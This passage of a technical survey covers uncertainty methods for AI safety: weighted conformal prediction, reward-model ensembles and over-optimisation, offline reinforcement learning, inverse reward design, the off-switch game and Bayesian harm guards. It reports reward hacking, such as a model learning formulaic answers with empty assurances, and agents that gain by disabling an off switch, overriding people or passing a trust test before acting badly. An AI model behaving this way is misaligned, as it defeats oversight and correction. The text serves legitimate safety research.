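Tibshirani and colleagues proved that a correction works under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between input and answer stays the same. Each input gets a weight equal to the ratio of its densities in the two conditions:

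$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{calibration}}(x)}$$

The threshold *q* is then the lowest score for which

$$\sum_{i:\,s_i \le q} w(x_i) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\Bigl[\sum_i w(x_i) + w(x)\Bigr]$$

where *x* is the new input. If all the weights are 1, this is the original rule. With the true weights, the intervals covered 90.8% of the shifted wing data.

Reweighting makes the calibration sample less informative. Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration images show snow, but half of the new images will. Each snowy image then gets a weight of 10, and each of the others about 0.53. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the weights' sum by the sum of their squares. Here it gives about 190, so the 1,000 images are roughly as informative as 190 images from the new conditions.

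In high dimensions the loss can be enormous. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, show that the effective size of a large sample is about *n*/ρ, where ρ is the average squared weight over the calibration distribution. If the coordinates are independent, their contributions to ρ multiply. For a standard Gaussian that shifts by 0.2 standard deviations in each of *d* coordinates,

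$$\rho = \left(e^{0.2^2}\right)^d = e^{0.04d}$$

| Coordinates | Factor by which the effective sample shrinks |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

A shift of 0.2 standard deviations in every coordinate is hard to notice in any single one. But with 1,000 coordinates, a typical new input has a weight of about *e*²⁰ and a typical calibration case about *e*⁻²⁰. Unless the calibration sample is enormous, the new input holds nearly all the total weight, so no finite threshold satisfies the rule. The coverage guarantee still holds, but the set is useless because it contains every answer.

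The effective sample size is only a rule of thumb. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions accurate reweighting needs a sample of about *e* to the power of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. For this Gaussian shift, that is *e*⁰·⁰²ᵈ, or about 500 million cases in 1,000 dimensions. This is far fewer than 10¹⁷, but the number still grows exponentially with the dimension. Agapiou and colleagues stress that the number of coordinates alone is not decisive. If only ten of the 1,000 coordinates shift, the factor for the effective sample size is still 1.5.

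The team also has to estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and converting its probabilities into ratios. In high dimensions, the classifier may separate the two samples almost perfectly and produce extreme weights. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, consider this estimation infeasible for raw text, so they first convert each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. But these lists typically have 384 to 1,024 dimensions, and the prediction sets can still grow to include every possible answer.

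Lin and colleagues' remedy is to replace the new input's weight with a constant, by default the largest weight among the calibration cases. This keeps the prediction sets informative, and it gave more reliable coverage than the ordinary method on exam questions from different subjects. But the exact guarantee requires the true weights, so they proved a separate bound for their version.

### Data that respond to the system's choices

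A system can also cause the shift itself. For example, a bank's lending rule affects who gets credit and therefore who later defaults. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study systems that are retrained until the predictor and the data stop changing each other. They ask how much data it takes to guarantee coverage at that point. The amount depends on *L*, a limit on how much the data can change for a given change in the predictor.

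Suppose the bank predicts a default rate θ and the actual rate is then *a* + *L*θ. The prediction is stable when θ = *a* + *L*θ, so

$$\theta = \frac{a}{1-L}$$

With *L* = 0.9, an error of one percentage point in *a* becomes an error of ten points in θ. Estimation errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so cancelling this amplification takes about 1/(1 − *L*)² times as much data, or 4 times as much for *L* = 0.5 and 100 times for *L* = 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro proved that when *L* is 1 or more, a method that has to work for every system with that *L* cannot guarantee both the coverage and a set that ever excludes anything, however much data it has.

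They also used real credit records to simulate applicants who respond to a credit-scoring model. As the applicants responded more strongly, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell well below the 90% target. Retraining the model to a stable point and calibrating on fresh data kept coverage close to 90%, but with wider intervals.

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An agent that improves its own policy shifts the distribution of its data with every update. If it estimates the risk of many candidate policies from past data and picks the boldest one that looks safe, it will tend to pick one whose estimated risk is too low by chance. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that conformal sets lose their usual guarantee for the same reason when they are used to choose a policy.

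Their method starts from a policy that is already known to be safe enough and limits how far the new one can depart from it:

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid x) \propto \min\bigl(\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a \mid x)\bigr)$$

If the safe policy takes an action 1% of the time and the new one 40%, a cap of β = 5 reduces the 40% to 5% before rescaling. The program raises β in steps and stops before the reweighted estimate of harm exceeds the limit α. The average harm is then at most α plus a term that is small if replacing one calibration case hardly changes the chosen β. The density ratios are easier to obtain here than for images or text, because the probabilities of the agent's actions are known. The exact weights still take too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.

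In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated protein design task. Without the cap, the share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80%. The cap limited this share, and with limits above 60% the search found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer trials. A limit of 60% is far too loose for most safety methods. The guarantee also requires the mix of situations to stay the same, and is again marginal.

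## Optimising against an uncertainty penalty

An agent's tendency to pick policies whose risk looks low by chance is an example of the optimiser's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that if a decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimated value, its true value will on average be lower than the estimate, even if all the estimates are unbiased. In their example, quoted in EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so it overstates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average.

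### Why search magnifies errors

The gap between the winner's score and its true quality grows with the number of options. Suppose five networks score 1,000 candidate answers that are all equally good. All five make the same error on any given answer, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 across answers. The most overestimated answer wins, and its score exceeds its true quality by about 3.2 on average. A test on randomly chosen answers would show no bias and a typical error of only 1. Because the five networks give identical scores, a penalty on disagreement does not change which answer wins.

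If the networks' errors are partly separate, averaging removes some of the problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse *J* members whose errors have a standard deviation of σ and an average correlation of ρ:

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right) \qquad \text{average disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

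The table applies these formulas to 1,000 equally good candidates with bell-shaped errors and σ = 1.

| Correlation between members' errors | Winner's excess score, 5 members | Winner's excess score, 100 members | Average disagreement, 5 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |

As the correlation rises, the members disagree less and the winner's excess score grows. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred members are only about as useful as two independent ones.

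Afrin and Shihab also proved that the members' scores alone cannot reveal the shared error. If every member scores one answer two points above another, the higher-scored answer may be two points better, or every member may overrate it by two points. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a human judgement.

Search can still be worthwhile. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an average score of 4.6, of which 2.3 is true quality and the rest is error. That true quality is far above average, though below the 3.2 of the best candidate. In this example, searching more candidates keeps improving the true quality of the one selected. More search can start to reduce true quality when errors are larger on some kinds of candidate, such as those unlike the training data,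 because the highest scores then come mostly from those candidates.

One remedy is to shrink every score towards the average, here by half. This corrects the estimate of the winner's value but doesn't change which candidate wins. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction depends on whether the goal is to estimate the winner's value or to choose the best candidate. To choose a better candidate, a safety method needs a correction that differs between candidates.

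### Pessimistic objectives

A pessimistic objective lowers a candidate's score when the ensemble members disagree about it. Two common versions, for members with scores *R*₁ to *R_k*, are

$$\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_k) - \lambda\,\text{variance}(R_1,\dots,R_k) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min(R_1,\dots,R_k)$$

Some methods subtract a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance. The table compares three answers at λ = 0.5, each scored by five members.

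| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.5 from each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One member overrates it | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Every member overrates it | 3 from each | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Between the first two answers, the mean selects the overrated one and both pessimistic rules select the sound one. If the third answer is available, all three rules select it.

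The multiplier λ depends on the units of the scores. If every score doubles, the mean doubles but the variance quadruples, so the team has to halve λ to keep the same ranking. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a default value. Developers who train a language model to earn high scores usually add a penalty of strength β for moving away from the initial model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The derivation imagines an adversary who may replace the believed distribution of scores *p* with a worse one, but pays β for each nat of divergence from *p*. The worst case is

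$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

This approaches the mean as β grows large and the minimum as β shrinks to zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β), so λ is 1/(2β).

This default can be far too strong. With β = 0.01, a value that several experiments use, λ is 50. For the scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the variance formula then gives 2 − 50 × 4 = −198, although no member gives a score below 1. The exact formula gives 1.00. Hahami and colleagues note that the variance formula is too pessimistic at small β, and accept that the adversary's β need not equal the KL penalty's.

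They also calculate that the variance estimated by an ensemble of only five members is typically off by about 71%. An optimiser can exploit this error too. Of 1,000 candidates with a true variance of 1, about ten will have an estimate below 0.075 by chance, so they will receive little penalty.

### Ensembles of reward models

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. It usually learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. If developers train the language model to earn high scores, the scores can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

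In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether pessimism prevents overoptimisation. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges. The researchers trained ensembles of smaller reward models on its preference labels, and in some experiments they first reversed 25% of the labels at random. The members of an ensemble, usually five, began from the same pretrained network and differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data.

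In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. With *n* up to 12,500, the researchers saw no over-optimisation under either pessimistic rule, but the plain mean led to it when the labels were noisy. All three ensemble rules raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model.

The researchers also used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the language model's weights. With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which reduced performance considerably. With noisy labels, disagreement between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised their mean score, but only by about 20% when the objective penalised variance. This suggests that the variance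 penalty worked as intended, by keeping the language model away from answers that only some members overrate.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a more mixed conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then made five reward models from each. Some ensembles combined reward models from different pretraining runs, and others used reward models from a single run. The table shows how often the best of 64 summaries beat one from the unoptimised model, according to a larger reward model.

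| Reward model used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five members from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five members from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

Even in the more diverse ensembles, members shared errors, and reinforcement learning amplified them. In a task that rewarded helpfulness, the share of answers containing lists rose from about 8% in the human preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, but became short and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Disagreement between members did not reveal these errors because the members extrapolated in the same way. Averaging the members' scores usually worked about as well as any pessimistic rule.

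The studies' designs explain much of the difference in their results. Coste and colleagues defined the gold model's preferences as correct, so their test could not detect errors in those preferences. If the gold model overrates lists, for example, an answer full of lists counts as good. Eisenstein and colleagues used human-labelled data and checked the answers for odd patterns. They also used a second judge that had not been trained on the same preferences, and it revealed more over-optimisation than the larger reward model did. A penalty on disagreement therefore protects against errors that differ between ensemble members, but neither study shows that it removes errors the members share.

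Disagreement can also be used to filter scores. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* that language models improved more when training used only low-uncertainty scores than when it used all of them.

Keeping a trained model close to the initial one cannot replace knowing where the data are thin. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) constructs a case with three options in which the data cover the best option well but include a bad option only once. If the bad option is one point worse, people still prefer it about 27% of the time, so that single comparison may well favour it. The paper proves that several popular training methods can then give the bad option too much weight, even when the trained model stays close to the initial one. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports a related problem in reasoning models, where more conservative training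 on fixed data increased reward hacking when training later continued on new answers.

### Results from 2026

Combining different evaluators does not necessarily prevent over-optimisation. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small language model on school mathematics without showing it the right answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator would reply "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but collapsed with much longer training while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic and included empty assurances that the answer must be right.

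The researchers then averaged the scores of four evaluators from different model families, one of which was the model in training. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly. Taking the minimum score instead of the mean might have worked better if at least one evaluator still gave the wrong answers low scores.

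A small amount of outside information helped much more. Accuracy remained stable when 10% of the evaluator's prompts included the correct answer, and declined slightly when 1% did.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports a success for uncertainty penalties in small control tasks. An agent moves through a grid where some squares are traps that pay a visible reward but count as harmful in a hidden evaluation. Singha's method divides each action's estimated value μ by a number that grows with uncertainty:

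$$\text{score} = \frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\,\sigma_m+\beta\,\sigma_h)}$$

Here σₘ is the disagreement among five value estimates, σₕ is the disagreement among three simulated human annotators, and α and β are weights. On a 10-by-10 grid, trap visits fell by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274. Other conservative methods, which do not use this kind of discount, did no better than the baseline.

In an ablation, ordinary learning led to 16.2 trap visits, and measuring both uncertainties without acting on them led to 13.5. Discounting by the value estimates' disagreement alone reduced visits to 4, discounting by the annotators' disagreement alone reduced them to 9, and discounting by both reduced them to about zero.

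The test favours the method, however, because Singha programmed the annotators to disagree about the traps. Real annotators may all like the same harmful shortcut. The agent's average return on the hidden evaluation was also still negative (−4.0, compared with −19.8 for ordinary learning), so it avoided the traps without performing the task well. The formula penalises uncertainty only when μ is positive. Doubling the denominator turns −10 into −5, which makes an uncertain harmful action look better. A safety method that represents harm by negative values would need to subtract a penalty for uncertainty instead of dividing by it.

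### Learning a policy from fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from recorded experience and cannot try out actions during training. This suits settings such as medicine, where experiments are dangerous, but it leaves the agent exposed to the optimiser's curse. The agent usually learns a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward after taking action *a* in situation *s*. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

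$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where *r* is the recorded reward, *s′* is the next situation, *a′* is the action the policy would take there, and γ is a discount just below 1. If the data contain no example of *a′*, its value may be far too high, and the policy chooses it for exactly that reason. The error then passes back to earlier situations, and no new experience corrects it.

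In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) train an ensemble of Q-functions and choose actions by the mean minus a multiple (usually 4 or 8) of the standard deviation. They find that how the members are trained is critical. Many earlier methods give all members the same pessimistic target, such as the mean minus the standard deviation of their estimates for the next state. Ghasemipour and colleagues instead give each member a target based only on its own estimate.

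Their analysis of very wide networks shows why shared targets can fail. The uncertainty about situation A depends partly on the uncertainty about a later situation B, with a weight that can be negative because of how networks generalise. Suppose the standard deviations are 1 for A and 4 for B, and the weight is −0.5. With shared targets, the program adds up the penalties, which gives 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, so the "penalty" raises the estimate by 1. With separate targets, each member combines its own errors before the program measures the spread. The penalty is then a standard deviation, which can't be negative. If the two errors are independent, it is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2. In 221 of 1,000 randomly generated toy problems, shared targets made at least one estimate too optimistic in this way.

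The difference also mattered on harder tasks. In one benchmark, a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze by combining pieces of recorded paths. The table gives scores on the largest maze for policies learned from two datasets.

| Method | Large maze, first dataset | Large maze, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method (IQL) | 39.6 | 47.5 |
| 4 separate Q-functions | 46.8 | 58.2 |
| 64 separate Q-functions | 72.6 | 71.4 |

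Ensembles with shared targets failed completely on the maze tasks. Ensembles that share most of their weights, including BatchEnsemble, failed with most settings. On simpler walking tasks, ensembles of 64 members did no better than ensembles of four. When the data came only from experts, ensemble disagreement was not enough, and the method needed an extra term that lowers the value of actions outside the data.

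The gains are real, but Ghasemipour and colleagues report the best settings for each task, which they found by running the trained policies in the simulator. A team with only recorded data cannot tune the multiplier this way.

Recent work has focused on that problem. *UNIQ* (2026) points out that the scale of disagreement depends on the task, and uses conformal calibration to put it on a common scale before applying the penalty. The calibration can use only recorded data, so its accuracy is uncertain when the new policy reaches situations outside that data. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that estimated uncertainty may not reflect how the environment behaves outside the data. It trains policies ranging from cautious to optimistic, and chooses among them in each situation once the agent can gather new experience.

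Researchers also disagree about what the penalty measures. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that some measures of ensemble variance mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A penalty based on such a measure can discourage an action merely because its outcome is random, even if the data describe that randomness well.

### Detecting and limiting over-optimisation

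The typical sign of over-optimisation is a proxy score (the score being maximised) that keeps rising while an independent measure of quality levels off or falls. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) reports this pattern for a language model trained with a single reward model. The proxy score rose throughout, while the score from a larger reward model rose early and then collapsed. The paper's own reward model, which merges several specialised parts into one network, generally did better than ensembles using the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty, but quality still declined somewhat after its peak.

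To detect this, a team has to check new outputs at intervals during optimisation, because old test cases do not show what the optimiser now produces. With 300 graded answers and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points, so a fall to 80% would be obvious and a fall to 88% would not. Human graders or known correct answers are better for this than another reward model trained on the same preferences, which may share the error. Afrin and Shihab show that mistakes in the check look exactly like an error shared by all members. They recommend two checks with unrelated errors, such as an exact verification program and a separate judge.

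Limiting the search helps, but only slowly. In the analysis of Afrin and Shihab, the winner's expected excess score over *K* candidates is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

where *v* bounds the variance of the average error and the members have no constant bias. In the opening example, cutting the search from a million candidates to 1,000 lowers the excess only from 4.9 to 3.2. Reinforcement learning can also move much further from the initial model than best-of-*n* sampling does, so a limit on the number of candidates is no guide to how long such training can safely continue. The team can stop when the independent checks stop improving, though this leaves the errors in the reward model.

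New labels can correct those errors if they cover the outputs that the optimiser now favours. A team might collect human comparisons of the highest-scoring answers, retrain the reward models and repeat. The comparisons should include answers that all the reward models agree on, because labelling only disagreements will miss the errors the models share.

Ensemble members are most useful when they have different weaknesses. Members that were pretrained separately are better than members that were only fine-tuned separately, but they still learn from similar text and the same human preferences. On tasks that allow it, a program that checks a calculation or runs code adds a different kind of evidence.

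## Building agents that defer because they are uncertain

An uncertainty penalty steers an agent away from plans whose outcomes it is uncertain about. Some researchers also hope to use uncertainty to build an agent that lets people correct it because it may have misunderstood its goal, or a guard that blocks any action that would be harmful under some plausible theory of the world. The proofs behind these proposals assume a correct Bayesian posterior, but an engineer has to use a network's estimate instead.

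### Treating the written reward as evidence

A reward function scores each outcome, and its designer usually writes it with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants her robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it, and a robot that maximizes the function as written may drive through it. Inverse reward design treats the written function as evidence about the function Alice intended.

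The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment where they test them. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. If φ̃ lists the average features of the robot's behaviour under the written reward in the training environment, the posterior for the intended weights *w* is

$$P(w \mid \text{written reward}) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

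where β expresses how good a designer Alice is, and *Z*(*w*) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards she might have written. The training environment has no lava, so every behaviour there has a lava count of zero. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and *Z*, and if the prior treats the weights as independent, its posterior equals its prior. The same thing happened to the weight on a pixel that was black in every training image. There it reduced accuracy, but here it correctly records that Alice's reward contains no information about lava.

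The robot samples several sets of reward weights from the posterior and plans for the worst of them. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the direct route takes 6 steps and crosses one lava cell, and a detour takes 10 steps. In four samples, the lava cell's weight is −8, −2, 3 and 7. These average 0, so a robot that maximises the average reward takes the direct route. In the worst sample, the direct route scores −14 and the detour −10, so the cautious robot takes the detour.

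The robot can pick one worst sample for the whole route or a separate one for each step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version much more robust, probably because they had a limited number of samples. Suppose a map has ten unfamiliar kinds of terrain, and each sample independently gives each kind a positive or negative weight with equal chance. Only one sample in 1,024 would give all ten a negative weight, so 100 samples have just a 9% chance of including one. But for any single kind of terrain, at least one of the 100 samples will almost certainly give it a negative weight.

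The experiments used grid maps, with 70% dirt and 30% grass in training and 5% lava in testing. In one version, the robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed during training. On the test maps, one sensor classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. This is a small case of confounding, because it is impossible to tell from the training maps which sensor matters. The posterior kept both possibilities, and the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised.

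In the hardest versions, the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 noisy numbers for each cell. When the designer fitted the reward directly to these numbers, the cautious robot avoided lava about as well as in the simple versions. When the designer instead trained a classifier on dirt, grass and target and based the reward on its outputs, both the cautious and the literal robot did worse. The classifier had to give lava one of the three familiar labels, and it was fairly likely to call at least one lava cell a target. Uncertainty about the reward could not help the cautious robot tell such a cell from a real target, because the reward depended only on the classifier's outputs.

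The method also needs a prior that assigns some probability to a good approximation of the intended reward. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighted sum of them would express what Alice wants. The robot also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as firmly as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to using the posterior well. KnowNo similarly uses conformal sets to decide when to ask a person.

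### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action with value *u* to the person, but it is unsure what *u* is. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait. The person knows *u*, so a rational person allows the action if *u* is positive and switches the robot off if it is negative. Compared with the robot's best choice on its own, waiting gains

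$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[u],0)$$

The robot's gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain about the sign of *u*. This gain is the value of the information in the person's decision. If the robot treated being switched off as a random event, waiting would have no advantage.

For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$$

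where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard bell curve. The table uses a mean of 1. The last column assumes that the person makes the wrong choice at a fixed rate, whatever is at stake.

| σ | Chance that the action is harmful | Gain from waiting | Human error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | 0.4% |

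Suppose the correct σ is 2 but the robot's estimate is 0.5, and each request takes up 0.05 worth of the person's time. The robot expects a request to gain only 0.004, so it acts without asking. Asking would actually gain 0.40, and 31% of such actions are harmful, not the 2% the robot expects. Understating the standard deviation fourfold makes the estimated gain about 93 times too small. The robot would also override anyone it believes errs more than 0.4% of the time, when it should defer to people who err up to 22% of the time.

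Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use a more realistic model in which people's mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. In this model too, the robot's incentive to wait grows with its uncertainty and shrinks as the person becomes less reliable. Refusing to defer is sometimes sensible. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Exaggerating the uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing which action to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The robot therefore needs an accurate σ, not just a ranking of actions by uncertainty.

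The gain from deferring also shrinks as the robot learns. If σ starts at 2, then 15 independent observations of *u*, each with a noise of 2, reduce it to 0.5. If the mean is still 1, the robot has good reason to stop deferring. But if all 15 observations come from one source and share the same error, they give only as much information as one observation. The correct σ is then 1.4, and deferring still gains 0.20. A robot that treats the observations as independent loses nearly all of its incentive to defer.

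The game assumes that the person is the only source of information about *u*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot has other sources, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends both on calibration and on what the agent can learn from sources other than the person.

### When the agent's model is wrong

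Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) how a programming error can remove an agent's incentive to defer. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general setting of the off-switch game, an agent pursues a person's goals while learning what they are. In Carey's example, a hidden parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal chance. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that the agent has a sign error and computes the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

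The faulty agent prefers the risky action for both values of θ, so nothing the person says about θ can change its choice. In 5% of cases the agent is faulty and θ is 1. These cases contribute −50 × 0.05 = −2.5 to the average result. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does. An off switch does not help, because the faulty agent expects to gain by ignoring it. The agent is uncertain about θ but does not account for a possible sign error. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failure.

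Hard-coding the agent to obey the switch raises the achievable average to 0.9, but only if the agent has no way to avoid the switch. Carey also tried rewarding the agent for shutting down. A large reward makes even a working agent shut down. A reward that exactly matches what the agent would lose by shutting down fails if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit. Carey recommends a small, verified module that can override the rest of the system, and a design that gives the system no reason to remove that module.

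Testing the agent's model against human behaviour may not reveal the fault. One proposal has an agent obey for a trial period and trust its own judgement afterwards only if its model predicted the person's orders well. Carey describes an agent whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. Every order the person gives counts as that action, so the agent predicts them all perfectly, but after the trial it carries out the bad one for ever. Like the lung network that relied on the scanner mark, it passes because the test data contain nothing that exposes the mistake. In a related result, Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that an agent whose model omits something the person cares about keeps making suboptimal choices indefinitely.

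Deference can also fail when the model is right. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, extended the game to 100 rounds with two possible actions, worth −1 and 1. If the robot proposes the bad action and the person orders a shutdown, the robot does better by staying on and proposing the other action in the next round. Giving the person a third reply, "wait", restores the incentive to obey, because a shutdown order then means that no action is worth taking. Freedman and Gleave also argue that people judge long plans less reliably than single actions, which gives the robot more reason to overrule them. Approving each small step is easier, but it takes so much attention that the best policy sometimes acts without asking.

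In the discussion under that post, a contributor defends the approach, arguing that every method can fail if programmers implement it wrongly. An assistant that asks before every minor action would be useless, but one that asks only when it is unsure would be better, provided that its uncertainty is calibrated. Other suggestions there include considering many different models of human behaviour, which reduces the risk of leaving out the right one but doesn't remove it.

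*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) takes deference out of the calculation of *u*. The agent has five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact and, last, doing the task. No expected gain on the task can then outweigh deference, so overconfidence about *u* matters less. But the design still depends on the agent's estimates of the world, because it measures impact using the agent's beliefs about what its actions do.

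### Guards that use the worst plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, asked how a guard could bound the probability of harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is right. A guard that follows the majority of theories can approve an action even when the correct theory predicts disaster, while one that blocks an action whenever any theory predicts harm would block almost everything. Their guard blocks an action if any theory that remains plausible predicts harm.

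The guard ranks the theories by posterior probability, then keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If any theory it keeps gives the action too high a probability of harm, the guard blocks the action. Suppose three theories have posteriors of 90%, 9% and 1%, and put an action's probability of causing harm at 0.1%, 2% and 60% respectively. The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.87%, so a guard that used this average would allow the action under a limit of 1%.

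| α | Theories kept | Bound on the chance of harm | Decision at a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | The first | 0.1% | Allow |
| 0.05 | The first two | 2% | Block |
| 0.005 | All three | 60% | Block |

The guarantee needs a true theory among the candidates, with some prior probability *P*\*. When the data come from that theory, the inverse of its posterior does not grow on average, so it is unlikely ever to become very large. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ*P*\*. If α is smaller than δ*P*\*, the guard therefore keeps the true theory at every step, and

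$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{\text{theories kept}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory})$$

This still holds under distribution shift if the true theory describes the shift correctly because, unlike the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction, it does not require new cases to resemble old ones.

The size of *P*\* determines whether the guard is useful. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, α has to be below 0.00005. If the true theory has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is high for a detailed theory of the world, α has to be below 4 × 10⁻³². With α that small, the guard also keeps very implausible theories, and almost any action will probably be unacceptable under some of them.

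Bengio and colleagues tested the guard on a small gambling problem with ten actions and 1,024 theories, few enough to compute the posterior exactly. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the run. With α near 0, the guard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guard performed much like one that used the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

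Pessimistic agents apply the same idea to choosing actions. Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an idealized agent that chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over a set of plausible world models, and can defer to a human mentor. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before, and that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. The proof again assumes that the true world model is among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could also help keep their guard from being too cautious.

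### The Scientist AI programme

Bengio's organisation, LawZero, wants to build such a guard at scale. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed argument for it so far.

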